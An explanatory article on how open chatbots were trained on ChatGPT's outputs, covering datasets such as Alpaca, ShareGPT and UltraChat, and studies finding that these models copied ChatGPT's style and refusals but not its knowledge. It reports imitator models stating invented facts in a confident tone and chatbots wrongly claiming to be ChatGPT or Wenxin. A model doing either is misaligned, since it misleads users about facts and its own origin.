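# How training on ChatGPT's outputs spread its style to other language models, and whether AI-written text is now one register

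## How were open models trained on ChatGPT's answers?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within about four months university groups and small companies were training their own chatbots on text that OpenAI's models had written. These chatbots picked up some of ChatGPT's phrasing and layout, and sometimes called themselves ChatGPT. This is one reason people now speak of "AI writing" as if it were a single register, the linguists' term for a way of writing that many authors share in one kind of situation, as in contracts, news reports or recipes. The resemblance may also have other causes, but this one is well documented because most of the groups published their methods and costs.

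### What the training does

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next in a text. Developers first train it on a huge collection of web pages, books and code, which produces a base model that only continues text. Given a question, a base model may answer it, but it may just as well add more questions, since the web is full of lists of questions. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) gave task instructions to GPT-3, a base model OpenAI introduced in 2020, and got mostly irrelevant, repetitive text that continued without stopping.

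Two further stages turn a base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on example prompts and answers so that it learns to answer similarly. In preference tuning, people or another model judge which of two answers is better, and training shifts the model toward the preferred kind. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes the recipe that OpenAI's researchers had published. People write the example answers for fine-tuning, then rank several answers to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the first model until its answers score highly with the reward model. Human writing and ranking are expensive, and the companies that pay for them often keep the results to themselves. Many open projects of early 2023 therefore replaced the human writers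 with an OpenAI model.

The arithmetic of supervised fine-tuning explains a good deal of what followed. Take a prompt $x$ and an example answer made up of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$. With $\theta$ standing for the model's adjustable weights, the training loss for this example is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The model assigns a probability to each token in an example answer, given the prompt and the answer so far. The loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, and training changes the weights to reduce it. If the answer opens with "Certainly" and the model gave that word a probability of 1%, the word adds about 4.6 to the loss. Once the model gives it 50%, it adds about 0.7. The loss doesn't include the prompt's tokens.

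The formula has no separate term for truth or style. It weights every token equally, whether the token is part of a courteous opening, a closing summary, a date or a chemical name. But habits of style recur in thousands of examples, while a given fact may appear in only one. From this difference in frequency alone, one would expect a model to learn the style of the answers sooner than the knowledge behind them, and experiments on these models largely supported that.

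Training one model on the outputs of another goes by the name of distillation. The teacher is the model whose outputs developers copy, and the student is the model that they train. In the classic form, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. If $q$ stands for those probabilities and $v$ runs over the whole vocabulary, the loss becomes

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{v} q(v \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) \, \log p_\theta(v \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

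Suppose the teacher would open an answer with "Certainly" 60% of the time, "Sure" 30% and "Here" 10%. Distillation from probabilities gives the student all three numbers, while a written answer shows only one of the words. Outside developers had only the written answers. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) explains that companies put such models behind an API (an interface through which other people's programs send prompts and receive text) that hides the next-token probabilities. These developers therefore used output distillation, fine-tuning on the teacher's text with the first formula.

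Training on a teacher's answers is similar to matching its token probabilities. If the answers are random samples from the teacher's own probabilities, the two losses agree on average, and enough text would pull the student toward the same target. Text is a noisier signal, so the student needs more of it. But any model can train on any text, whereas matching probabilities token by token is simple only if teacher and student split text into the same tokens. That made it easy to train unrelated base models on one teacher's writing.

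### From 175 tasks to 52,000

A group without users first needed many prompts. Wang and colleagues had shown how to generate them with a language model. They wrote 175 tasks by hand, each with an instruction and one worked example. Their program put eight instructions at a time into a prompt, six from these tasks and two that GPT-3 had generated earlier. GPT-3 then continued the prompt with new instructions.

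GPT-3 then generated an input and an answer for each new instruction. For most tasks, it wrote the input first. That order worked badly for classification tasks, which have a small fixed set of possible answers. When the task was to spot grammatical errors, for example, GPT-3 mostly wrote sentences without any. For classification tasks, the program therefore had it write the label first and then a matching input. A filter discarded new instructions that overlapped too much with one already in the pool or that mentioned images or graphs. The program added the rest to the pool and repeated the cycle.

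Wang and colleagues collected 52,445 instructions and 82,439 instances. One of them checked a sample of 200 and found that the instruction, input and answer were all valid in only 54% of cases. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on this data still raised its score on unseen tasks, measured by overlap with reference answers, from 6.8 to 39.9. Wang and colleagues suggest that flawed examples can help too, since most had the right format or were partly correct. GPT-3 generated the data it was trained on, so the process didn't introduce another model's style.

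Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford (2023), in *Alpaca*, used the same method with a different teacher model. They had access to LLaMA, a family of base models from Meta whose weights leaked online in the same period. Starting from the same 175 seed tasks, they bought 52,000 instructions with answers from OpenAI for less than $500. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA took three hours and cost less than $100. In a small blind test judged by five of the researchers themselves, Alpaca's answers beat the teacher's by 90 to 89. At such a low price, that result was enough to attract imitators. The Decoder's *How ChatGPT data poisons open-source models* describes an "Alpaca formula" that many open projects reproduced.

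Alpaca was trained on the outputs of text-davinci-003, an instruction-following model of the GPT-3.5 generation, not those of ChatGPT. Press accounts often confused the two, including VentureBeat's *Databricks releases Dolly 2.0, the first open, instruction-following LLM for commercial use*. Alpaca's answers were typically shorter than ChatGPT's because text-davinci-003 wrote shorter answers.

A record in Alpaca's format has three fields, of which the middle one can stay empty. Here is an invented example:

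```
instruction: Explain why leaves change colour in autumn.
input:       (none)
output:      In autumn, trees stop making chlorophyll, the pigment
             that makes leaves green. As it breaks down, yellow and
             orange pigments that were already there become visible.
```

### Conversations that users had posted

A language model wrote nearly all of Alpaca's prompts. ShareGPT, a website where people published their conversations with ChatGPT, offered prompts from real users along with ChatGPT's replies. LMSYS, a collaboration between Berkeley and several other universities, fine-tuned LLaMA on about 70,000 of these conversations to create Vicuna (2023).

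A ShareGPT record holds a whole conversation. An invented example might begin with the same question about autumn leaves, typed in lower case and without a question mark. ChatGPT's answer restates the topic, gives the pigments in a numbered list with each name in bold, and ends with a sentence that starts with "Overall". The user then asks for a version for a seven-year-old, and the second answer begins "Sure! Here's a simpler explanation". Training computes the loss on both answers and uses the questions as context.

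LMSYS adapted Alpaca's training code to such records. It computed the loss only on the chatbot's side of the conversation, raised the maximum length from 512 to 2,048 tokens, and cut longer conversations into segments. The team also converted the saved web pages back into Markdown, a plain-text notation in which asterisks mark bold type and hash signs mark headings, so the model was trained to reproduce the layout of ChatGPT's answers as well as their words. Training the 13-billion-parameter model cost about $300. LMSYS released the weights and the code but not the conversations.

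Other groups bought answers in bulk. *GPT4All* (Anand, Nussbaum and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company Nomic AI collected roughly a million answers in one week of March 2023 from GPT-3.5-Turbo, the API counterpart of ChatGPT. The prompts came from public datasets, including questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow. The team then removed refusals, malformed output and very short answers, which left 437,605 pairs of prompts and answers. It dropped one source of prompts entirely because so many of the answers were a single word. Removing refusals must have taken out ChatGPT's stock sentence that starts "As an AI language model", and removing the shortest, plainest answers must have made the training data wordier than GPT-3.5-Turbo's original output.

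Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations*, built a dataset called UltraChat without human users. ChatGPT proposed 30 broad topics, then 30 to 50 subtopics for each, then questions on every subtopic. Other opening lines came from lists of well-known people, places and things, from requests for 20 kinds of text such as stories and emails, and from passages of web text with instructions attached. Two copies of the model then talked to each other, one as the user and one as the assistant. The simulated user kept taking the assistant's role when its prompt contained only the conversation so far, so the researchers had to add instructions that gave it a personality. They also deleted its excessive thanks.

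UltraChat contains 1,468,352 dialogues averaging 1,467 tokens each, or about 2.2 billion tokens in total. Alpaca's dataset has fewer than 5 million, based on the averages that Ding and colleagues give. An OpenAI model wrote nearly all of UltraChat, including the questions, but the team computed the loss only on the answers when they fine-tuned LLaMA on it.

### How one teacher reached many base models

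Later projects combined datasets like these. For *Koala*, Geng, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) at Berkeley gathered about 60,000 ShareGPT dialogues and kept 30,000 after removing duplicates and non-English dialogues. They added a corpus of 27,000 ChatGPT answers and 60,000 human answers to the same questions, Alpaca's 52,000 examples, and several sets of answers that people had rated. The resulting model, again based on LLaMA, was therefore trained on text from two OpenAI models as well as from human writers.

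The Berkeley group also trained a version on only the ShareGPT dialogues and the paired corpus. Human raters judged it slightly better than the version trained on all the data. Geng and colleagues caution that the difference may not be significant, but they concluded that developers could perhaps build an assistant entirely from the outputs of larger models if the prompts resembled those of real users. Developers who followed that advice had a reason to leave out human-written answers.

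Researchers also reused ChatGPT's answers to train other base models. Gudibande and colleagues combined about 50,000 ShareGPT dialogues, the 27,000 ChatGPT answers from the paired corpus and 10,000 exchanges from chat servers with ChatGPT bots, and fine-tuned both LLaMA and the much older GPT-2 on the mixture. They note that the material was free and did not require using OpenAI's API. ChatGPT wrote all the answers, but the users' queries were varied. Word overlap between a query and its closest match in the set averaged 8%, compared with 61% in a standard collection of instructions.

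Meta's license allowed only research use of LLaMA, so Nomic repeated its procedure on GPT-J, an older base model that businesses could use freely, and added ChatGPT's poems, raps and short stories to the data. A later version used LLaMA again, with 739,259 pairs. In the autumn of 2023, *Zephyr* (2023) used UltraChat's dialogues to train Mistral 7B, a base model from the French company Mistral. By then, base models from at least four developers had been trained on answers written by OpenAI's models. *AIR* (2025), an analysis of what makes preference data effective, still drew its prompts from UltraFeedback and from a ShareGPT collection generated with GPT-4.

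### A teacher's taste

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) offered a second way to train models on a teacher model's output, using its judgements instead of its answers. The project collected 63,967 prompts, including 20,000 from ShareGPT and 10,000 from UltraChat. Four models, picked at random from a pool of 17, answered each prompt, which gave 255,864 answers. GPT-4 then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It received all four answers to a prompt together and had to write a reason for each score.

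*Zephyr* used such scores as training data. For every prompt, its developers labelled the answer with the highest average score "chosen" and one of the other three, picked at random, "rejected". They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the model's weights to make the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model. GPT-4's scores therefore determined which answers the model learned to favour, even when both came from models unconnected to OpenAI. If GPT-4 gives higher scores to long answers with headings, for example, the model learns to favour them even from answers that GPT-4 didn't write.

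Cui and colleagues saw part of this problem and included models of several sizes from the same family, so that one style of writing would appear in both good and bad answers and a student model would not mistake the style for quality. This guards against an accidental link between style and quality in the data, but does little about the judge's own preference for a style. It is harder to say how far GPT-4's preferences differ from people's. A reward model trained only on GPT-4's scores picked the answer that people had preferred in about 67% of cases, averaged over four datasets, compared with 50% for guessing. But people also disagree among themselves, and the reward model makes its own errors, so the remaining third doesn't measure how far GPT-4 differs from people.

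Some of the text that came with the labels was also written by OpenAI's models, because the pool of 17 models included GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. With four models drawn at random for each prompt, at least one of those two would have answered about 43% of the prompts. The pool also included Alpaca and Vicuna, so some of the remaining answers came from models trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models.

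### What OpenAI forbade, and who did without

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2023), in the version of 14 March, prohibited much of this. Customers could not "use output from the Services to develop models that compete with OpenAI". Another clause banned scraping and any other automated extraction except through the API. The same document assigned to users all of OpenAI's rights in the output, which they could publish or sell as long as they complied with the terms, but training a rival model on it was still a breach.

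ShareGPT made it less clear whether OpenAI's terms applied, since people who collected conversations there got them from a third party. Hartford argues in *Demystifying OpenAI's Terms of Use with Regards to Dataset Licenses* that the restriction binds the person who used the service, but not others who use the text once that person has shared it. This is a blogger's interpretation, not a court ruling. The university groups were more cautious. Taori and colleagues prohibited commercial use of Alpaca, partly because of OpenAI's terms, and LMSYS and the Koala team attached similar conditions to their public demonstrations. OpenAI has kept the ban in later versions of its terms and has one in its *Business Terms* too. The practice has continued despite the ban, with newer models now supplying the training text.

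The clause was an obstacle for companies with customers. Databricks, a data-analysis firm, had trained its first chatbot, Dolly, on Alpaca's dataset. Its chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, told SiliconANGLE (2023) that he had to say no when customers asked whether they could use Dolly commercially. Databricks then held a contest among its 5,000 employees to write a replacement dataset. Willison, in *Free Dolly*, reports that they produced 15,000 prompts with answers, which the company released under an open licence together with Dolly 2.0, a model built on the base model Pythia. Nomic soon added this human-written set to its own data, alongside the answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo.

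OpenAssistant was a larger attempt to do without a teacher model. More than 13,500 volunteers wrote prompts, replied in the role of the assistant and ranked each other's replies. The corpus contains 161,443 messages in 35 languages, including 69,614 in the assistant's role. Kilcher and colleagues count 8,576 messages as synthetic and concede that some volunteers may have used automated tools to enter text despite the safeguards. They also gave the volunteers guidelines calling for assistant replies that were polite, helpful, concise, friendly and aware of safety, and found that models trained on the corpus followed these guidelines closely. These models therefore also learned a common assistant's manner, but from people who were following written instructions.

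## Which of ChatGPT's habits did the student models pick up?

Unlike OpenAssistant's volunteers, who worked from written guidelines, models trained on ChatGPT's answers had only those answers to learn from. They still picked up a style that regular users of ChatGPT would have recognised. A typical answer opened with a short overview that restated the question, followed by a list with one point per item and a closing paragraph that summed up the list, often starting with "Overall". The models sounded confident whatever the subject and tended to refuse requests that looked harmful.

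Gudibande and colleagues print a pair of answers that shows a student model copying ChatGPT's format but not its accuracy. The question is how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. REINFORCE adjusts how a program chooses actions using only the rewards the program collects. Actor-critic methods add a critic, a component that estimates how good a situation is, which makes the adjustments less noisy. ChatGPT's answer has an overview, three numbered points and a last paragraph beginning "Overall", and it is mostly correct. The student's answer has the same parts in the same order, but with four bullet points in the middle. The first bullet is wrong to say that standard REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, because REINFORCE has no critic. The researchers judged the whole answer inaccurate, but someone new to the subject couldn't tell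 from the writing which of the two answers to trust.

### How close the imitation came

The students in that study were GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion. The researchers fine-tuned them on up to 150 million tokens of ShareGPT dialogues and other ChatGPT text from the web, and on smaller subsets to see how the amount of data mattered. To measure style, they compared a student's answer with ChatGPT's answer to the same prompt. Because ChatGPT rarely answers the same way twice, they also compared two of its own answers to each other, which gives a rough ceiling for how closely any imitator could match it.

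With a ceiling and a starting point, one can work out how much of the distance the student covered:

$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{base model}}{\text{second ChatGPT answer} - \text{base model}}.$$

When ChatGPT's answer contained a list, the untuned LLaMA also produced one in 13% of cases, the student with the most training data in 81%, and ChatGPT on its second attempt in 83%. The student therefore closed 68 of the 70 percentage points between the untuned LLaMA and ChatGPT, or about 97% of the gap. The last two columns below show this calculation for all five of the study's measures.

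| Match with ChatGPT's answer | LLaMA | Student, 20M tokens | Student, 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer | Gap closed at 20M | Gap closed at 150M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Also uses a list | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% | 53% | 97% |
| Also has a summary paragraph | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% | 72% | 87% |
| Shared words (overlap score) | 19.5 | 40.4 | 42.5 | 49.2 | 70% | 77% |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 79% | 94% |
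| Authoritative tone, judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | all | all |

Much of the change came in the first 20 million training tokens. Tone had reached ChatGPT's level by then, and only the use of lists moved much closer to ChatGPT's over the remaining 130 million. Word choice finished furthest from ChatGPT's level, which makes sense because the words in an answer depend on its claims as well as its style.

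These shares slightly overstate how closely the students imitated ChatGPT. The figures for lists and summaries cover only prompts where ChatGPT used the feature, so a model that put a list in every answer would score 100% for lists. LLaMA is also a low baseline because it often failed to follow the instruction, so some of the rise in shared words must come simply from answering the question. The comparison lacks a student trained on human-written answers, which would show how much of the rise comes from assistant training in general. Still, the students' layout matched ChatGPT's about as closely as ChatGPT's own second attempt did, which is a high degree of imitation from text alone.

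### Refusals came along too

OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to avoid offensive output and decline questionable requests. The students picked up some of this caution even though nobody had written safety examples for them. Gudibande and colleagues tested them on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings that language models tend to continue offensively, and scored the results with Perspective, an automatic toxicity rater. The students' output became less toxic as their training data grew, because they learned to abstain much as ChatGPT did. This saves developers who want a cautious assistant an expensive round of data collection, but those who don't want ChatGPT's refusals have to filter them out, as Nomic did for GPT4All.

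A model can learn to refuse from very few examples. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 prompts and answers. Thirteen of the prompts were toxic or malicious, and the researchers wrote answers to these that declined some or all of the request and explained why. The resulting model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, for example by refusing to give out a celebrity's address. It did worse when the harmful purpose was only implied, and it responded safely to six of the ten prompts with malicious intent. Models therefore seem to learn how to refuse more easily than when to refuse. The same may well be true of students that learned from ChatGPT's refusals, but the toxicity scores can't show whether it is.

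### Knowledge did not follow

Human judges initially thought the student models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. About 70 crowd workers compared answers to 255 new prompts without knowing which model had written which. They rated roughly 70% of the best student's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. Geng and colleagues had reported a similar result for Koala, which matched or beat ChatGPT in over half the cases in their user study.

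Training on the broad mixture of ChatGPT dialogues didn't improve the students' scores on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects), HumanEval (short programming tasks) or Natural Questions (questions about facts of the kind found in Wikipedia). On Natural Questions, the 13-billion-parameter model fell from 20% to 15%, while ChatGPT scored 31%. By the measure used for style, the gap between them widened by 45%. More imitation data didn't help, but a larger base model raised scores on every benchmark.

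Gudibande and colleagues attribute the contradiction to style. A fluent, well-organised and confident answer looks correct, and crowd workers without expertise or much time miss the errors. The study left out programming prompts because these workers couldn't review them reliably. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as the crowd workers', with a slightly stronger preference for ChatGPT. Geng and colleagues had already noticed that their model, Koala, invented facts in a very confident tone, and they suspected that small models take on the confident style of larger ones before they reach the same accuracy.

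Narrower data gave a better result. The Berkeley researchers took ten question-and-answer pairs from the Natural Questions validation set and had ChatGPT generate 6,000 more like them, with answers of only a few words. Training on these raised the 13-billion-parameter model from 20% to 27%, which closes 64% of the gap to ChatGPT. A developer can therefore copy one ability from a teacher model by collecting examples of it, even when a much larger set of general conversations doesn't improve it.

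It is less clear how much of either change was a change in knowledge. Natural Questions counts an answer as right only if it exactly matches a reference answer. A student trained to reply in full, polite sentences may be marked wrong even when its reply contains the right answer, while a student trained on three-word answers avoids the problem. Gudibande and colleagues suspect a tension between conversational training data and such benchmarks. Solved examples in the prompt would matter here, but they report three in one place and none in another. The fall to 15% and the rise to 27% therefore probably overstate how much knowledge the models lost and gained. The flat MMLU scores are better evidence that broad imitation added no knowledge, since the style of a reply matters less on a multiple-choice test.

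The peer-reviewed version of the study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), added a test that depends less on stored facts. The students summarised news articles and were scored on overlap with reference summaries. The 13-billion-parameter model's score rose from 27.3 to 30.7 after training on general dialogues, or to 33.6 after training on ChatGPT's summaries. ChatGPT scored 39.9, so the two kinds of training closed 27% and 50% of the gap. General dialogues helped here. This is unsurprising, since the prompt supplies the facts and the model has to follow an instruction and write tidily. The 2024 version is also more favourable to imitation. It says that copying a teacher is useful for teaching a model to follow instructions and avoid toxic output, but keeps the finding that it doesn't make up for a weak base model.

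### Why style comes first

Because the training loss weights every token equally, a recurring habit counts for far more than a fact stated once. Some invented numbers show by how much. Suppose that 20,000 of 50,000 answers end with a paragraph starting "Overall", and that the base model gives this word a probability of 2% at that point. Raising the probability to 50% lowers the loss by

$$\log\frac{0.50}{0.02} \approx 3.2$$

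in each of those answers, or about 64,000 in total. Now take the year in which some bridge opened, mentioned in a single answer. If training raised the probability of the right year from 1% all the way to 90%, it would save about 4.5, once.

Training adjusts a model's weights in small steps, each meant to reduce the loss on a few examples. The adjustments toward "Overall" point in roughly the same direction and accumulate, while those toward thousands of unrelated facts point in many directions and are each repeated little. Gudibande and colleagues made only one pass through their data, so most of the rarer facts appeared in training a single time.

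Habits also carry over to new questions in a way that facts don't. A model that has learned to end an explanation of autumn leaves with a summary can do the same for mortgages, but the year of the bridge is useful only when someone asks about the bridge. Even a student that memorised every fact in its training dialogues would mostly show ChatGPT's style when tested on other topics. The dialogues also cannot cover much of what ChatGPT knows, since fine-tuning data of this kind is about a thousandth of the text used in pretraining, by the Berkeley researchers' rough comparison.

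When the teacher knows more than the student, imitation also trains the student to guess. The loss rewards the student for stating a bridge's date, for example, whether or not anything in its earlier training supports that date. Over many such examples, the student learns a general habit of giving specific answers without the knowledge behind them. Gudibande and colleagues mention this as a reason developers might avoid imitating a stronger model at all.

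### How much does fine-tuning change?

If fine-tuning mainly teaches style, a small number of examples should be enough. Zhou and colleagues proposed a strong version of this idea, the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later stages teach it which format to use with users. They fine-tuned their model, LIMA, on 1,000 examples, mostly from Stack Exchange, wikiHow, Reddit and their own writing. The answers they wrote themselves usually acknowledged the question before answering it, in one consistent tone. People judged LIMA's answers to be as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases, and tended to prefer them to those of a LLaMA model of the same size trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. Evidently, a model can learn an assistant's manner without training on a chatbot's outputs. But the test relied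 on people's preferences, which had also made ChatGPT's imitators look better than they were.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had a fine-tuned assistant write an answer, always taking its most probable token. At every position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the assistant's next token. For Meta's Llama 2 and its chat version, the two models had the same top token at 77.7% of positions, and the assistant's token was among the base model's top three at 92.2%.

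They called the remaining tokens "shifted", and found that these made up between 5% and 7% of tokens in each of three pairs of models. One pair was Llama 2 and a version of Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. The shifted tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank" in a courteous opening, "1" at the start of a list, "sorry" or "cannot" in a refusal, and "Remember" before a closing reminder. Names and facts were mostly the ones the base model would have chosen too. The models in each pair differed most at the start of an answer and less as it went on.

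The count understates the effect of fine-tuning, because at each position the base model is given everything the assistant has already written. Once the text reads "Thank you for asking! Here are some", even an untuned model will probably continue with a polite list. A few changed tokens can redirect a whole answer, so a 5% difference in tokens doesn't mean that 95% of the answer would have been the same without fine-tuning. The small difference does suggest that the base model could already write this way and needed only a small change to start doing so.

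Lin and colleagues prompted a base model to answer like ChatGPT, without changing its weights. The prompt, about a thousand tokens long, described a helpful assistant and gave three example answers modelled on the habits of ChatGPT and similar assistants. Each example had a friendly restatement of the question, a detailed list where it suited, and a short summary. OpenAI's models judged the results on a five-point scale. With this prompt, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters averaged 4.33, up from 3.18 with plainer examples and close to the 4.46 of Vicuna, which was fine-tuned from the same base model. Part of the improvement came from safer answers to harmful prompts, and OpenAI's models may give higher scores to OpenAI's style.

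The depth of the change, however, depends on the training method. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues, 2024) compared full fine-tuning, which adjusts all or most of a model's weights, with LoRA, which trains far fewer parameters. With LoRA, the model mainly learned how to begin its sentences and took the rest from what it already knew. With full fine-tuning, its word choices differed from the base model's throughout the sentence. The deeper change did not improve the answers, and models tuned with LoRA on 1,000 examples were more factual than fully fine-tuned models trained on 326 times as many.

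The fully tuned models had picked up content from their training data, but often attached it to the wrong subject. When asked about the largest and shortest words in English, one of them drew on training examples about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom. Experts examined 1,000 invented phrases from such models and traced 87% to training examples on related concepts. For models tuned with LoRA, they traced 13.9% of 500 phrases. The experts had to judge where each phrase came from, and a common phrase will appear in a large dataset by chance, but chance alone would not produce such a difference between the two methods.

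Ghosh and colleagues also found that imitating a style can itself cause errors. A model trained on LIMA's long and thorough answers would often begin correctly, run out of facts, and fabricate the rest to reach the usual length. When the researchers had GPT-4 shorten the training answers, the new student fabricated less and scored higher on factuality, though its answers had somewhat less depth. A weaker model that imitates ChatGPT's full, many-pointed answers has too little knowledge to fill them, which may partly explain what went wrong in the answer about REINFORCE.

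### When skill does transfer

Ghosh and colleagues excluded step-by-step solutions made to improve a model's reasoning from their conclusions, and training on them does seem to have different effects. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned base models on increasing numbers of worked solutions and had GPT-4o sort the remaining mistakes. Their tasks included GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems on which Gudibande and colleagues had seen no benefit from ChatGPT dialogues. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, but reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling up to the full size of the training set. Accuracy $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as a power law, $P \propto D^{1/b}$, where $b$ is a constant fitted for each model and task.

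They also trained two versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, each on 1,000 examples. The version trained on LIMA's general answers solved 14.7% of the mathematics problems, and the version trained on worked solutions solved 46.5%. When asked which response it preferred, GPT-4o chose the LIMA version's in 84.4% of cases and the other's in 0.24%, a clear case of a judge rewarding the manner of an answer over its correctness.

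The explanation from frequency can accommodate this result if what recurs in the training data includes procedures as well as style. Every worked solution breaks a problem into smaller questions and carries each result into the next step, just as every chat answer ends with a summary, while the facts change from one example to the next. The experiment leaves open whether training gave the models new reasoning ability or taught them to use what they had, and Raghavendra and colleagues allow for both. The solutions also came from the benchmarks' own training sets, not from a chatbot, so the experiment tested the effect of the kind of data and not of distillation itself.

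Later distillation used the same kind of data, written by a teacher model. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released smaller Qwen and Llama models that it had fine-tuned on solutions from its reasoning model R1, and these students became much better at mathematics. The pessimism of 2023 therefore holds for training fairly weak base models on general conversation, as developers were doing then, but not for everything a student can learn from a teacher's text.

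### The teacher's style or the base model's?

None of these experiments establishes that a student model's style comes from its particular teacher. Each base model may have a way of writing that survives fine-tuning, or all assistant training may produce about the same style. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran two small experiments that bear on this, using a classifier trained to predict which of two models had written a response.

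In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned two unrelated base models, Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Google's Gemma 2 (9 billion), on ChatGPT-written dialogues from UltraChat. Because both models had trained on the same teacher's outputs, a classifier could tell them apart only 59.8% of the time, down from 96.5%. Guessing would give 50%, so the classifier lost about four-fifths of its advantage over chance.

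For the other experiment, they kept the base model fixed and varied the teacher. They had the assistant versions of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 answer UltraChat's prompts, and trained one copy of Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on each set of answers. The classifier told the two students apart with 98.9% accuracy. Since the students had started from identical weights and learned from answers to prompts in the same collection, the difference between them came from their teachers. This is evidence that assistant training does not always lead to the same style.

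ChatGPT wasn't a teacher in the second experiment, and each experiment used only one pair of fairly small students. The classifier also compares the students with each other, so its low score for the pair trained on UltraChat doesn't measure how close either came to ChatGPT. The evidence for that is still the older comparison of lists, summaries and tone. The 59.8% score is also above the 50% expected by chance, so some trace of the base model survived training on ChatGPT's dialogues (about 1.5 million, if Sun and colleagues used the whole set).

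## Why do models from other companies say they are ChatGPT?

A student model can copy its teacher's name along with its lists and summaries. If someone asks ChatGPT who made it and posts the conversation on ShareGPT, a model trained on that conversation learns to reply "OpenAI". Since 2023, chatbots from several other companies have given this reply, and some users have taken it as proof of copying. In *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) asked 208 people what causes such errors. About 30% suspected plagiarism, and 36% thought the model had learned wrong information from its training data. But a model can learn the wrong name in several ways, some of which involve no deliberate copying.

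### Where a model gets its name

A language model can get its maker's name only from text. Companies' own apps often give the model that name in hidden instructions before each conversation, but programmers who use the model through an API usually get it without those instructions. Without them, the model produces a name as it does any other word, based on what followed similar questions in its training text. Li and colleagues likewise attribute wrong names mainly to fine-tuning that fails to teach the right one.

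OpenAI's own models have also misidentified themselves. Users who asked GPT-4 through the API which version it was sometimes got "GPT-3" or "GPT-3.5". OpenAI must have collected most of GPT-4's training text before releasing the model, so the text included plenty about GPT-3 and very little about GPT-4.

For a student trained on ChatGPT's conversations, the obvious source of a wrong name is the fine-tuning data. Some developers who used ShareGPT conversations deleted answers that contained stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", or the word "OpenAI". Because such a filter matches only exact wording, it misses paraphrases and replies in other languages, and it also deletes harmless answers about OpenAI's history. A student that has seen no answer to "Who made you?" will still give one, based on whatever its base model learned. A developer who wants the right name therefore has to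 add examples that state it. A small number should be enough, as it was for refusals.

The base model may have learned the wrong name from web pages that quote ChatGPT. The Hindu reported that in late 2023 a user posted a screenshot of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, declining a request by citing OpenAI's policy. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, replied that the web was full of ChatGPT's outputs and that xAI had picked some up by accident. Wccftech's *Why is Elon Musk's Grok AI regurgitating ChatGPT's responses verbatim* (2023) reproduces his post, which also called the problem very rare. His explanation is plausible because people post many chatbot answers online, but xAI had an obvious interest in people believing it, and nobody outside the company could check it against the training data.

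A model could also answer "OpenAI" without having seen any quoted conversations. News articles about chatbots mention ChatGPT more than any rival, so "OpenAI" is a likely way to finish the sentence "I am an AI assistant developed by". Models do guess like this. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) noticed that models sometimes invented products such as "PersonGPT" during their tests. When the researchers asked each model who had developed PersonGPT, the Llama, Gemini and GPT models made up an answer.

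When a model guesses which chatbot it is, its most likely answer depends on the language of the conversation. Google's Gemini-Pro sometimes called itself Wenxin, the chatbot of the Chinese search company Baidu, when users wrote to it in Chinese. Google's earlier chatbot, Bard, said yes when a user asked in Chinese whether Baidu had developed it, and again when the user repeated the question in English. The user's question had supplied Baidu's name, and Bard's earlier replies then became part of the text it was continuing, which helps to explain why chatbots seem to insist on a mistaken identity. Google may also have trained these models on Chinese web pages that quoted Wenxin, and we can't tell from the name alone whether a model learned it that way or guessed.

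### Spark and DeepSeek-V3

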